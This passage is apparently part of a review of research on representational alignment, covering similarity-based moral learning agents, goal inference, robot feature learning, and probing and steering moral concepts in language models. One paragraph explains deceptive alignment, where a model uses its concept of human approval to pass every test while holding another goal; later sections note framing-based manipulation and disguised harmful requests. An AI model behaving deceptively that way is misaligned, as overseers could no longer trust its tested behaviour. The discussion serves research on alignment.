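Suppose the user rated two actions −2 and −1, and that in the user's representation $c_p$ is 0.2 and $c_g$ is 0.6. An agent with the same representation predicts −1.5 for the new action. If the agent instead puts $c_g$ at 0.1, it predicts −0.25 and treats a fairly bad action as almost harmless. If it has the right $c_g$ but puts $c_p$ at 0.7, it predicts −1.06. Both agents are wrong about a similarity by 0.5, but the mistake in $c_g$, which relates the new action to the old ones, makes the prediction error nearly three times as large.

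A mistake of that kind can reverse the sign of a prediction. Suppose the user rates hitting a dog at −2 and pruning a cactus at +2, and the two actions have a similarity of 0.2. If hitting a lizard has a similarity of 0.6 to hitting a dog and 0.1 to pruning a cactus, its predicted rating is −1.25. An agent that swaps those last two similarities, because it represents lizards as close to cacti, predicts +1.25.

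Wynn and colleagues conclude that errors in a new action's similarity to the rated ones also matter more than errors in the rated actions' similarity to each other when there are many rated actions, but the formula supports this less clearly. Suppose the new action has similarity $c_g$ to each of $n$ rated actions, and the rated actions all have similarity $c_p$ to each other. The prediction is then $c_g \sum y_i / (1 + (n-1)c_p)$, where $y_i$ are the ratings. With 25 rated actions and both similarities at about 0.2, a small error in $c_p$ changes the prediction roughly 83% as much as an equal error in $c_g$. If $c_g$ is 0.3 instead, the error in $c_p$ has the larger effect. The advice to concentrate on how new cases relate to old ones is therefore soundest when there are very few ratings.

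To connect these errors to an alignment score, Wynn and colleagues treat the entries of each table as independent random numbers. If two tables have a correlation of $\rho$ and the same average and spread, the typical gap between matching entries is proportional to $\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$. The gap grows fastest near perfect agreement, so a fall in the correlation from 1 to 0.9 already produces almost a third of the gap between unrelated tables. Like the channel argument, this calculation ignores how real errors cluster.

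### Simulated ratings

Wynn and colleagues first tested the prediction with invented actions, each with a morality score between −3 and 3. At each step the agent chose from ten actions drawn at random from 50. It used Thompson sampling, which samples a plausible rating for each action from the agent's current beliefs and takes the action with the highest sampled rating. The agent therefore mostly picks actions it expects to be good but sometimes tries ones it is uncertain about. The run ended once the agent had taken the best available action five times in a row.

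A perfectly aligned agent received a similarity table computed from the true morality scores, in which two actions were similar if their scores were close. To reduce alignment, the researchers replaced the scores of up to 50 actions with random ones before computing the table. They did over 2,300 runs with Gaussian process regression, kernel regression and support vector regression.

Better-aligned agents learned faster and did less harm. The correlation between alignment and average reward was between 0.65 and 0.75, depending on the method, and that between alignment and the number of immoral actions was between −0.70 and −0.80. Below a certain level of alignment, an agent with the similarity table did worse than a baseline agent that had no table and learned about each action separately. The final paper shows this level only in a graph. In an earlier version, which used 100 actions, Wynn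 and colleagues report that an agent with an alignment of about 0.35 still did noticeably better than the baseline, so the harmful range in that set-up was below that value.

These simulations confirm the mathematics but provide little evidence about human representations. The table came from the same scores the agent had to learn, so a perfectly aligned agent started with most of the answer and needed only a few ratings to work out which end of the scale was good. Human similarity judgements depend on much besides morality, and testing whether they help requires real data.

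### Ratings and similarity judgements from people

For the human study, Wynn and colleagues wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, adapted from the "Justice" category of ETHICS, a dataset of everyday moral situations. The actions ranged from stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper to paying for a cup of coffee. Two hundred people rated how similar the actions were, with more than 20 ratings for each of the 1,225 pairs. Another 200 rated the actions from 0 to 100 on ten scales, with 20 people per scale. The scales covered morality, fairness, honesty, compassion, integrity and loyalty, but also social status, popularity, enjoyability and difficulty.

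The agents' similarity tables came from 20 language models. Sixteen were embedding models, which turn a sentence into a vector, and four were versions of GPT, which the researchers asked to rate each pair. None agreed closely with people. GPT-4 had the highest correlation with the human table, at 0.396, followed by GPT-4o at 0.363, and the lowest was 0.063. The GPT models' correlations may be slightly low because the researchers asked them how "related" two actions were, whereas people judged how similar they were. For example, paying a taxi driver and refusing to pay one are closely related but not very similar.

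Each agent used one model's table and learned by kernel regression, whose predictions have the same form as those of a Gaussian process. In the learning phase, it chose 1,000 times from 25 of the 50 actions and received the human rating, plus some noise, after each choice. In the generalisation phase, it chose among the other 25 without further feedback. The researchers repeated this 100 times per model and correlated the model's alignment with the agent's results. An action counted as "bad" if people had rated it below 50.

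| Value | Reward while learning | Reward on unseen actions | Bad actions while learning | Bad actions among unseen ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | 0.36 | 0.63 | 0.14 | −0.69 |
| Integrity | 0.23 | 0.61 | 0.22 | −0.51 |
| Loyalty | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.10 | −0.56 |
| Social status | 0.13 | 0.55 | −0.19 | −0.66 |
| Compassion | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.13 | −0.56 |
| Popularity | 0.24 | 0.45 | −0.20 | −0.58 |
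| Honesty | 0.08 | 0.41 | −0.12 | −0.29 |
| Fairness | 0.15 | 0.35 | −0.18 | −0.34 |
| Enjoyability | 0.31 | 0.23 | −0.15 | −0.22 |
| Difficulty | 0.13 | −0.24 | −0.17 | 0.22 |

Alignment mattered most for unseen actions, as expected, because an agent that can try an action learns its rating directly. For nine of the ten values, agents with better-aligned tables earned more on unseen actions and took fewer bad ones.

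The evidence for safe exploration is less consistent. For morality, integrity, loyalty and compassion, better-aligned agents took more bad actions while learning. Wynn and colleagues found that these agents took more actions rated just below the cut-off of 50 but far fewer rated near zero. That would still be safer, but they found this explanation after seeing the results. A future study could add up the harm done instead of counting every action below a cut-off.

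The difficulty scale is the exception. According to the main text, alignment had no significant effect on unseen actions, and the correlation in the appendix is negative. Wynn and colleagues suspect that how hard an action is depends on the person, so the ratings have little to do with a shared human representation. This explanation is less convincing given another of their results. An agent that used the human similarity table itself earned an average of 66 on the difficulty scale for unseen actions, against 43 for an agent with an irrelevant table. People's similarity judgements therefore contained useful information about difficulty, even though the better-aligned language models did not capture it.

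The statistical support is also weaker than it looks. Wynn and colleagues report that nearly all the correlations are significant at $p < 0.0001$. With 20 models, only a correlation above about 0.75 could reach that level, so they apparently counted the 100 runs of each model as separate observations. Random variation between runs weakens correlations calculated this way, so the relation between the models' average results could be stronger than the table suggests. But the comparison still involves only 20 models, several of them closely related.

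A model's agreement with people on how similar rated actions are to unseen ones predicted rewards on unseen actions better than its agreement on how similar rated actions are to each other (0.77 against 0.50 for morality). Wynn and colleagues take this as confirmation of the theory that mistakes about new actions hurt performance more. But there are 625 pairs of the first kind and 300 of the second, so the first measure is probably less noisy. It also predicted rewards better during the learning phase for eight of the ten values, although the agent had no use for those similarities then. A less noisy measure of a model's general quality would explain both results.

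### Whether human likeness explains the benefit

The strongest evidence comes from experiments that changed alignment directly. Wynn and colleagues moved each language model's table in steps towards the human one, and the agents' results improved significantly for every model. In the second version of the paper, they also corrupted the human table by varying amounts, and its remaining alignment had a correlation of 0.89 with the agent's average reward. The human table also did better than every language model's. Differences in the models' size or training cannot easily explain these results, because only the table changed.

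The human table may have helped, however, because it already contained moral judgements. A person who compares stealing a quarter with refusing to pay a taxi driver will probably notice that both cheat someone out of money. If participants rated wrong actions as similar because they were wrong, the table gave the agent part of the answer, as it did in the simulations. The result would then show that an agent that already knows something about human morality learns the rest faster, which is useful but less surprising than the claim that a human-like picture of the world helps in itself. One could test this directly by removing from the human table whatever the differences in moral ratings can predict, then running the agents again. Both sets of judgements are available with the paper, so this would be easy to do.

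Their control experiment does not settle the matter. It rewarded the agent for the length of an action's description and compared the human similarity table with one based only on length. While learning, each table did better at its own task:

| Similarity table | Reward based on | Average reward while learning | Average reward on unseen actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Morality | 80.0 | 71.3 |
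| Length | Morality | 44.1 | 51.6 |
| Human | Length | 70.2 | 48.3 |
| Length | Length | 80.4 | 44.3 |

On unseen actions, the length table did slightly worse than the human table even at predicting length. Wynn and colleagues attribute this to a few unlucky splits of the actions into two sets of 25. The experiment shows that human similarity is not the best guide to everything, and that an irrelevant table is a poor guide to morality. It does not compare the human table with a relevant but less human one, such as one recording only whether an action harms someone.

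The data also limit the result. All 50 actions came from one category of moral situation, and 23 of the descriptions begin with "Demand" or "Refuse". Most of the demands are unreasonable, so a model could learn something about their ratings from the first word alone. The participants were English speakers in the United States, and averaging their ratings hides disagreement between people and cultures.

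The agent also cannot revise its table of similarities, whereas a language model that learns from human feedback changes its representations as it learns, so a poor starting point may matter less for the language model. Wynn and colleagues also had nine chat models play the game directly, by listing the actions and their past rewards as text. Most took fewer than one immoral action per run on average, and the correlation between alignment and reward was only 0.1. The models had already learned enough about morality from earlier training that there was little difference between them on this task.

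### From "necessary" to "helpful"

Wynn and colleagues weakened their claim as they gathered more evidence. In the first version, from December 2023, they had only simulations and called representational alignment "a necessary (although not sufficient) condition for value alignment". By March 2024 they had data from people and had changed the wording to "helpful (although not sufficient)". That version also mentions a counterexample, in which the agent did well with GPT-3.5's similarity table even though its alignment with people was only 0.147. The final version keeps the softer wording and ties it to safe exploration.

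The change was right, because even the simulations had not supported the stronger word. The baseline agent had no similarity table, yet it could still learn by trial which actions people approved of. Human-like similarity can reduce the number of ratings the agent needs and the number of harmful actions it tries. It becomes necessary only if ratings are too few, or a single bad action too harmful, for the agent to learn what people approve of in another way. Those conditions matter a great deal for safety, but they cover only part of value alignment.

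### Generalisation in models that keep learning

In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) tested a premise of the kernel argument on language models without freezing anything. They trained four open models to follow one value at a time and measured how the models' adherence to other values changed. They drew 66 values from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and trained on 49 of them. They tested the models on scenarios in which two values supported different actions.

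Let $a$ be the degree to which a model followed value $v_2$ before training on value $v_1$, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $a'$ the degree afterwards. The effect of the training is

$$G(v_1, v_2) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{a' - a}{1 - a} & \text{if } a' \ge a \\[2ex] \dfrac{a' - a}{a} & \text{if } a' < a \end{cases}$$

A value of 0.5 means training on $v_1$ closed half of the remaining gap to perfect adherence to $v_2$, and −1 means it eliminated adherence to $v_2$.

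Liu and colleagues then asked whether the similarity of two values could predict this effect. Similarity between written descriptions of the values, measured by a separate embedding model, barely predicted it, with a correlation of 0.05. The best methods compared the model's own internal activity as it processed responses that supported or opposed each value, and they reached 0.45. The highest possible correlation was about 0.89, because training on one value can affect a second more than training on the second affects the first, while a similarity score is the same in both directions.

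The premise that learning spreads between similar values therefore holds to a moderate degree in models whose representations can change, but the similarity that matters is the model's own. The embedding model that did so badly here was also one of the 20 whose tables Wynn and colleagues used. Their agents had to generalise according to the table they received, whereas a trained language model generalises according to its internal similarities. An outside measure of how alike two values sound is therefore a poor substitute for examining those internal similarities.

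Liu and colleagues did not compare the models' similarities between values with people's. A model that groups values as people do would plausibly generalise as people would, and adding human judgements about the same 66 values would test this.

### Inferring goals from what people do

Behaviour is often easier to collect than ratings. In inverse reinforcement learning, a system watches someone act and infers the reward function that best explains their actions. The reward function is a formal description of what the person is trying to achieve. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) argue in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* that this goes wrong if the system ignores how the person understands the situation. For example, someone standing in a bicycle lane has probably not noticed it, but a system that assumes they have might conclude that they want to be hit by a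 bicycle.

The standard method uses Bayes' rule. If $\zeta$ is the observed sequence of actions and $R$ a possible reward function, then

$$P(R \mid \zeta) \propto P(\zeta \mid R)\, P(R)$$

To calculate $P(\zeta \mid R)$, the observer assumes that the person plans well, apart from some random error, and knows how the world works. Rane and colleagues drop the second assumption. They build on a psychological theory, value-guided construal, according to which people save effort by planning with a simplified version of a problem that leaves out some details. The observer then has to infer both the reward function and the simplified version, $\tilde{T}$:

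$$P(R, \tilde{T} \mid \zeta) \propto P(\zeta \mid R, \tilde{T})\, P(R, \tilde{T})$$

In their example, Alice wants coffee and strongly prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a closed courtyard that she can reach only through an unlocked building. If she doesn't know the building is unlocked, she goes to the fast-food restaurant, and an observer who assumes she knows will infer that she prefers the fast-food restaurant.

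Suppose that 95% of the time, Alice goes to the place she prefers among those she thinks she can reach. An observer sees her go to the fast-food restaurant on two days when the courtyard is closed, and to the bakery on one day when the courtyard is open.

| Alice prefers | Knows the building is unlocked | Probability of these three choices |
|---|---|---|
| Bakery | Yes | 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.002 |
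| Bakery | No | 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.857 |
| Fast food | Yes | 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.045 |
| Fast food | No | 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.045 |

The standard observer considers only the rows marked "yes" and gives the bakery a 5% chance of being her favourite. If all four combinations were equally likely at the start, an observer who considers them all gives it 90%.

Rane and colleagues also state a mathematical limit on how much worse a system could do by ignoring construals. With a discount rate of $\gamma$, which sets how much the future counts, and a largest possible reward of $|R|^{\max}$, the gap in performance is at most

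$$\frac{\gamma\, |R|^{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2} \cdot \max_{s,a} \lVert T(\cdot \mid s,a) - \tilde{T}(\cdot \mid s,a) \rVert_1$$

The last factor is the largest difference between what an action really does and what the person thinks it does. The limit only restricts how bad the result can get, and it rises steeply as the future counts for more. It is uninformative in cases like Alice's. Someone who thinks an open door is locked is as wrong as possible about what happens on walking into it, so the last factor is 2. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, the limit is then 180 times the largest reward, although no two courses of action can differ by more than 20 times that reward. The case for modelling construals therefore depends on the experiments.

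### Mazes with hidden shortcuts

Rane and colleagues tested the idea in simple mazes, each with a pink goal, a yellow goal and several blue blocks. Most squares in a block were impassable, but a few lighter ones, called notches, were shortcuts. Some simulated walkers used the notches, while others treated each block as solid. Each walker also preferred either the pink or the yellow goal, which made four kinds of walker. The researchers showed each kind in three mazes.

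The standard observer and the one that modelled construals did about equally well on three of the four walkers. They differed on the walker who preferred pink but ignored the notches. This walker could reach the pink goal in only one maze and settled for yellow in the other two. The standard observer confidently concluded that the walker preferred yellow, while the observer that modelled construals correctly inferred a preference for pink.

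The researchers then showed the same routes to 100 people and asked whether each walker knew about the notches and which goal the walker preferred. For each of the three easy walkers, 98% or 99% of people identified the preference correctly. For the hard one, 70% did, which is well above chance, but almost a third made the standard observer's mistake. Across the four walkers, people's answers correlated at 0.97 with the observer that modelled construals and at 0.76 with the standard one.

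The 70% figure is more informative than those correlations, which are each based on four data points. It shows that people can take another person's understanding into account, but not that they do so unprompted. The instructions explained that a goal may seem inaccessible to someone who isn't paying attention to notches, and participants had to say whether each walker knew about the notches.

The observer also had the advantage of knowing beforehand that notches were the only thing a walker might overlook, whereas real situations contain many such details. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that their hard-coded model would not be enough outside the laboratory. A later study, *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025), applies the same framework to simulated drivers who tend to overlook objects such as patches of ice.

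Considering more explanations also makes it harder to reach a conclusion. If the observer in the coffee example only sees Alice on days when the courtyard is closed, it cannot tell whether she prefers fast food or doesn't know about the building. After three such days it gives the bakery a one-in-three chance, and more such days will not change that. This uncertainty is better than being confidently wrong, but to learn more, the observer needs to see her in varied situations or ask her.

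### Modelling a person's concepts or sharing them

Rane and colleagues describe their result as a case for concept alignment, meaning that a system and a person use the same concepts. In *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) argue more generally that this has to come before any attempt to align values. The maze experiment supports a slightly different claim. The successful observer's representation of the maze differed from the walker's, because it included the notches and also allowed for the possibility that the walker didn't know about them.

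A system that shared Alice's picture of the city would correctly infer that she likes the bakery, but it could not tell her about the unlocked building, and it would misread a neighbour who uses the building every day. A useful assistant needs both an accurate representation of the world and a model of how its user sees it. Training a system's own representation to match a human average, as AligNet does for images, provides at best part of that user model.

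*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) trains a system to infer people's goals from their behaviour, using examples labelled with the correct goal rather than assumptions about how people plan. Such a system could in principle learn that people who walk around a block often want what is behind it, without any theory of construals. However, someone has to know the goals to label the examples.

A system that models a person's concepts perfectly can still misjudge what the person values. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses human feedback that mixes what people want for its own sake with what they want because it leads to something else. For example, a person may rate having money highly because of what it buys. A system that shares the person's concept of money exactly may still misread that rating and pursue money for its own sake. The paper proves that even slightly confusing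 the two kinds of wants can cause severe misalignment in a simple example.

### Robots that learn which features matter

Robotics researchers face the same problem with more practical constraints. *Aligning Human and Robot Representations* (Bobu, Peng and colleagues, 2023) reviews over 100 papers on how robots represent tasks. In one example, a person watching a robot carry a coffee mug may care about the mug's angle and its distance from a laptop. If the robot's representation lacks one of these features, no amount of feedback about it can have the right effect, and the robot will attribute the person's reactions to something else. In another example, a cleaning robot that represents only the amount of dust it collects can collect the most by dumping the dust and sweeping it up again.

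They propose a measure of alignment that differs from those used for vision models. If $\phi_H$ is the person's representation of a series of observations and $\phi_R$ the robot's, alignment is

$$\psi(\phi_R, \phi_H) = -\min_F \sum_s \lVert F^\top \phi_R(o_R) - \phi_H(o_H) \rVert^2 - \lambda \dim(\Phi_R)$$

The first part measures how well a linear transformation, $F$, can recover the person's representation from the robot's across all situations $s$. The observations $o_R$ and $o_H$ can differ because a robot's sensors don't pick up the same information as human eyes. The second part adds a penalty, scaled by $\lambda$, for each extra dimension in the robot's representation, because irrelevant features make false correlations more likely.

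A robot scores well on this measure if it represents everything the person considers important and little else. This suits a robot that must learn from a few demonstrations, but a robot would also score worse for knowing about an unlocked building that its user had overlooked. Bobu and colleagues recognise that a robot may know something useful that the person does not, and suggest that it should then teach the person. They also say they have no practical way to find the best representation by this measure, which serves mainly to compare methods.

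Few studies have measured alignment of this kind. In one that the review describes, a robot that had learned individual features from people had a third of the alignment error of a robot that worked directly from its raw observations. This advantage disappeared when the learned features were noisy. Similarly, Wynn and colleagues found in simulations that a poor similarity table was worse than none. Giving a system human concepts is therefore not automatically safer than letting it learn from scratch, because distorted versions of those concepts can mislead it.

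A robot that could recognise its misalignment might stop and ask before learning the wrong thing. Existing methods for detecting misalignment estimate how well the robot's current features explain what the person does, or check whether several copies of its model disagree. Bobu and colleagues point out that these methods do not reliably distinguish a missing feature from ordinary human error. If someone's corrections seem inconsistent, the person may be careless or may be reacting to something the robot cannot represent.

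In *SIRL*, Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023) tried to obtain the right features by asking people which movements of a robot arm are similar. People see three movements and pick the odd one out. Training then moves the representations of the two similar movements closer together and pushes the third away. The robot then uses a particular user's choices between pairs of movements to learn what that user wants. Different users can share one representation, since two people may both notice how close a mug is to a laptop even if only one of them minds.

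In simulation, the method produced better representations than methods that used no human input and methods that learned the features and preferences together. The simulated person answered every question perfectly, using four features hidden in an input of up to 2,037 numbers. With real people, the improvement was much smaller but still statistically significant. The researchers thought it was smaller partly because robot movements are hard to judge on a screen.

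Some participants also found it hard to decide how much weight to give each feature, so the researchers concede that answers about similarity may partly reflect preferences. The same may be true of the moral similarity ratings that Wynn and colleagues collected. This matters in robotics because a representation shaped by one user's priorities may suit the next user less well. *SIRL* also learned from simplified descriptions of a scene. *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (2024) extends the approach to camera images and uses people's preferences to align the robot's visual representation, so it no longer tries to keep the representation separate from preferences.

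## Moral concepts inside language models and whether behaviour follows them

A robot whose representation leaves out laptops cannot learn to keep coffee away from them. A language model starts with much more, because its training text describes many acts of cruelty, generosity and theft, along with what people thought of them. If the model has formed the moral concepts that people use, developers may only have to find them and make its behaviour depend on them.

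Human-like moral concepts can make a language model safer, more robust and easier to interpret only if four things are true. The model must have human concepts such as cruelty or fairness, not just the words for them. Researchers must be able to locate these concepts inside the model, and its behaviour must depend on them. That dependence must survive further training and deliberate pressure from users.

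### The argument from natural abstractions

Much of the reasoning behind this hope comes from the AI safety researcher John Wentworth, whose natural abstraction hypothesis holds that the world itself favours certain concepts. For example, predicting where a tree will be tomorrow requires a few facts about the tree and almost none about its molecules, so very different learners should all arrive at something like the concept "tree". The later Platonic representation hypothesis is similar but concerns how models measure the distance between items.

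Wentworth applied the idea to values in his 2020 essay *Alignment By Default*. A system that learns to predict data about people has to model what they want, because that explains much of what they do. If developers then trained the system briefly on imperfect feedback, it might adopt its existing concept of what people want as its goal, since that would be simpler than learning every quirk of the feedback.

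He gave this outcome only about a 10% chance. He was much more confident that the things people care about are natural abstractions, which he put at about 70% and later at least 85%, though he distinguishes these things from human values as a whole. Most of his doubt is therefore about what happens after the model has the concepts.

The main objection is that a system can represent what people value without acting on it. A model that predicts text has to represent how cruel people behave as well as how kind people do, and representing both doesn't make it favour kindness. Representing human values could even be dangerous. If training rewards behaviour that people approve of, a model with some other goal could use its concept of approval to pass every test, and the more accurate the concept, the harder the model would be to catch. Safety researchers call this deceptive alignment.

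The experiments in which Wynn and colleagues gave agents a table of similarities could not test this objection, because those agents could predict ratings only from the table and their behaviour had to follow it. A language model, by contrast, has many internal representations and may use any of them.

### Whether models have human moral concepts

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) examines seven open base models, trained only to predict text, and an instruction-tuned version of each, trained further to answer requests. The study uses moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity.

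For each foundation, the researchers assembled about 200 short scenarios, and they did the same for breaches of social convention. They then computed a direction in the model's internal space:

$$v = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{i \in A} h_i - \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{j \in B} h_j$$

Here $h$ is the model's internal vector at the last word of a scenario, $A$ is the set of scenarios about one foundation, and $B$ is a comparison set. To test the directions on ordinary language, the researchers gave the models Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation and measured how far each post's vector extended along each direction.

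In all seven base models, each of the five directions distinguished posts about its foundation from baseline posts, so the models had learned these distinctions from text alone. But the separation was modest. At the best layer, posts about a foundation scored 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations higher than baseline posts on average. If the two groups differ only by a shift of that size, a post about the foundation outscores a baseline post about 55% to 69% of the time, where chance is 50%.

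Hu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found in *The Straight and Narrow* that the part of a model's internal space that carries moral content is partly shared between English and Chinese. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) found that the directions for different moral foundations are only partly separate. It found no sign of the split that moral foundations theory predicts between care and fairness on one side and loyalty, authority and sanctity on the other.

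Li, Teng and Wang reached a much less favourable conclusion in *Mechanistic Origin of Moral Indifference in Language Models* (2026). They started from prototype theory, which the psychologist Eleanor Rosch developed in the 1970s. In this theory, people organise a concept around its central cases and judge other cases by their similarity to those. A robin is a more typical bird than a penguin, and torturing an animal is a more typical act of cruelty than making a sarcastic remark. In the simplest mathematical version, the prototype of a category is the average of its members' vectors, and the typicality of a new case is its similarity to that average.

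Li, Teng and Wang built about 251,000 "moral vectors" from Social-Chemistry-101, a collection of everyday social rules that people had written and labelled, and compared them with the internal representations of 23 language models. The models often failed to separate opposed moral categories, and often missed how typical an example was of its category. The researchers call this moral indifference. Larger models and models at later stages of alignment training had the same faults.

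The two studies can both be right, because they measure different things. Suppose a model represents three actions with three numbers each:

| Action | About care | About property | Good or bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comforting a crying child | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Mocking a crying child | 3 | 0 | −1 |
| Returning a lost wallet | 0 | 3 | 1 |

The last column separates good from bad perfectly, so anyone who knows to check it can tell the two apart. Yet the cosine similarity between comforting and mocking the child is 0.8, while that between comforting the child and returning the wallet is only 0.1. Overall similarity groups kindness with cruelty because both acts concern a child in distress. Lampinen and colleagues found the same effect in small networks, where the properties that varied most had the most influence on similarity.

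Yu and colleagues' directions instead distinguish one kind of moral concern from another, or from a breach of convention. A model could pass that test while representing kindness and cruelty as nearly the same thing.

Which result matters more depends on how the representation is used. A monitor that reads a single direction can work well on the model in the table. A learner that extends human ratings to new cases by overall similarity would do badly with the same model, because it would predict that people who approve of comforting a child also approve of mocking one.

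### Whether researchers can locate the concepts

Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues found in *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction in Language Models* that safe and unsafe concepts separate along one direction if researchers choose the right layer. Showing that a direction represents the intended concept, and not something that usually accompanies it, is harder than finding the direction. In 2025, Yang, Chen and colleagues pointed out in *Does Representation Intervention Really Identify Desired Concepts and Elicit Alignment?* that nobody had examined whether directions represent the intended concepts, even though many methods for changing models' behaviour depended on it.

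Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) have since run a careful test in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*. They observe that an unfinished sentence such as "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" concerns morality, calls for a judgement of someone's conduct, and contains the word "morally". A component that affects the model's answer could be responding to any of these properties.

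To tell these apart, the researchers wrote pairs of phrases that differ by a word or two. In some pairs the difference was moral, such as comforting or mocking a crying child. In others it concerned prudence (inspecting or forgetting the tent before a camping trip), manners, taste or evidence. A third group described things or situations without judging anyone's conduct. Five people who did not know the intended categories rated the pairs, and 227 pairs passed this check. The researchers showed these to 14 open models, with and without the word "morally".

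They first looked at attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier words into the current position. For each pair, they ran the model on the worse version but copied in one head's output from the better version, then recorded how much the answer changed. If $e_{ih}$ is the effect of head $h$ on pair $i$, the head's share of the total effect is

$$\text{share}_{ih} = \frac{|e_{ih}|}{\sum_{h'} |e_{ih'}|}$$

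The comparison had to use shares because raw effects were misleading. In one model, 442 of the 512 heads seemed to respond more to moral pairs than to neutral ones, but only because nearly every head had larger effects on the moral pairs. The researchers chose ten "moral" heads per model using an earlier set of pairs, then compared these heads' share on the new moral pairs with their share on the pairs about other norms. The ratio was 1.00 when the sentence included "morally" and 0.90 when it did not, so the models were using the same heads to judge theft, rudeness and carelessness.

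Removing these heads' output eliminated a fifth to a quarter of the models' preference for the better version. On scenarios from the ETHICS dataset, it eliminated 37–39% of the difference between acceptable and unacceptable conduct. Removing ten random heads eliminated only 1–3%.

The researchers also examined sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that break a model's internal vector down into a few active "features" out of thousands. Many interpretability researchers hope that each feature will match a concept. In one small model, 91 features had seemed to distinguish moral from neutral text. The researchers then swapped the last words of the prompts and measured the features' average activation again:

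| Content of the phrase | Ends in "morally" | Ends in a neutral word |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | 0.150 | 0.007 |
| Neutral | 0.096 | 0.001 |

The features mostly respond to the word "morally". A safety monitor built on them would flag a harmless sentence about the weather that ended in that word and miss a description of a theft that didn't.

The models do contain information about which norm a pair involves. After five example sentences, their answers about what a pair was "a matter of" matched the human category 81–92% of the time. In eight models, the researchers removed or replaced the direction that carried this information for moral pairs. The preference for the better version of those pairs fell by 2–11% in seven of the eight, and by less, if at all, for other pairs. These models therefore have a specifically moral concept that influences their preferences somewhat, but the general machinery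 for evaluation accounts for most of the preference.

Intervening on a model's "moral" components to make it safer will probably also change how it judges manners and prudence. People may not have a separate faculty for moral judgement either, since psychologists disagree about whether one exists.

### Whether a model's judgements depend on the concepts

The most direct test is to change the representation and see whether the answer changes. Yu and colleagues added a multiple of the direction for a moral foundation to the model's internal vector, a technique called steering. They then had the model complete a standard questionnaire about moral attitudes. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the score for that foundation rose or fell steadily with the amount added. Steering also shifted answers to questionnaires about general values and political ideology. Small amounts of steering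 left the models' general abilities intact.

These experiments show that the directions can influence a model's statements about its values. The model may not normally rely on them, though, because a strong enough intervention can change an answer through a mechanism the model seldom uses.

Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz studied normal use in *Decoded but Unused* (2026). They took 100 moral dilemmas from *Attack on Titan* and *Game of Thrones* and wrote a sympathetic, a condemning and an abstract version of each. They asked the base and instruction-tuned forms of one small model, Gemma-3-4B, for a verdict on each version and compared the model's scores for "Yes" and "No".

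They also trained probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property from a model's internal representation. The probes distinguished sympathetic from condemning versions with 92% accuracy in the base model and 97% in the tuned one, but the difference affected the verdict only in the tuned model. There, the sympathetic version shifted the gap between "Yes" and "No" by 12.18, which multiplies the odds of "Yes" by almost 200,000. In the base model, the shift was 0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero.

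The geometry changed in the same way. In the base model, at the layer where the effect was strongest, the direction separating the two versions was nearly at right angles (about 87 degrees) to the direction separating "Yes" from "No". In the tuned model the angle was about 72 degrees, so a sympathetic account now pushed the model towards "Yes". Replacing the output of ten attention heads with their average reduced the shift from 12.18 to 5.04, while doing the same to random heads had almost no effect.

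A successful probe therefore does not prove that a model acts on what the probe reads. Base models may still use moral information but not treat a yes-or-no question as something to answer. Liga and colleagues instead gave base models unfinished sentences, which suit how such models learn, and found heads that were necessary for the models' moral verdicts. The division of roles among these heads was much the same before and after instruction tuning. The successful probes may also have relied only on emotional vocabulary, since they scored at least 85% at every layer, including the earliest, where a network has processed little beyond the individual words.

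A stronger tie between representation and verdict is not always desirable either. A sympathetic retelling of the same event changed the tuned model's verdict, a weakness that a manipulative user could exploit. In 17 dilemmas, however, the sympathetic version made the verdict on the act harsher, which is reassuring because a wrongdoer was telling the story in 15 of them.

The direction for sympathetic framing was also related to other judgements. It aligned with the difference between "True" and "False" about half as strongly as with the difference between "Yes" and "No", and more weakly with "good" and "bad". It had almost no relation to neutral pairs such as "cat" and "dog". This fits a broader pattern in language models, where one dominant internal axis represents both what a model treats as good and what it accepts as true. Pushing a model along that axis leads it to construct reasons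 that fit its evaluation, even when this makes its answers less accurate. Steering a model to be more approving may therefore also make it more credulous.

### Training moral categories directly

If models do not organise moral situations as people do, developers could train them to. Li, Teng and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models*. Their experiment is so far the most relevant to the claim that human-like moral representations make a language model safer.

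Ordinary alignment training shows the model a situation and raises the probability of the right response, such as "that would be cruel". The method in this study, representational similarity optimisation, adjusts the model's internal vectors without supervising its responses. It trains the vectors to group situations as human moral judgements do, with opposed categories apart and each case placed by how typical it is of its category. AligNet took a related approach with everyday objects.

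The researchers expected this to help because attackers often disguise harmful requests in unfamiliar wording. People usually still recognise the intent, and prototype theory suggests this is because a disguised case still resembles the central cases of its category. A model that has only learned which answers to give may lack a comparable way to recognise the intent.

To test the idea, they trained models in both ways on the same 251,334 human moral annotations:

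| What the training adjusted | Stated moral judgements | Internal moral categories | Resistance to attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses | Learned as intended | Largely unchanged | Worse |
| Representations | More modest gains | Reorganised | Better |

The improvement in resistance held across model sizes, benchmarks and attack strategies. In their earlier paper, Li, Teng and Wang had reorganised moral features in a single model, Qwen3-8B. The altered model won 75% of pairwise comparisons on Flames, a benchmark of adversarial prompts. Two equally good models would each win about 50%, and the win rate does not measure how often the altered model still fails.

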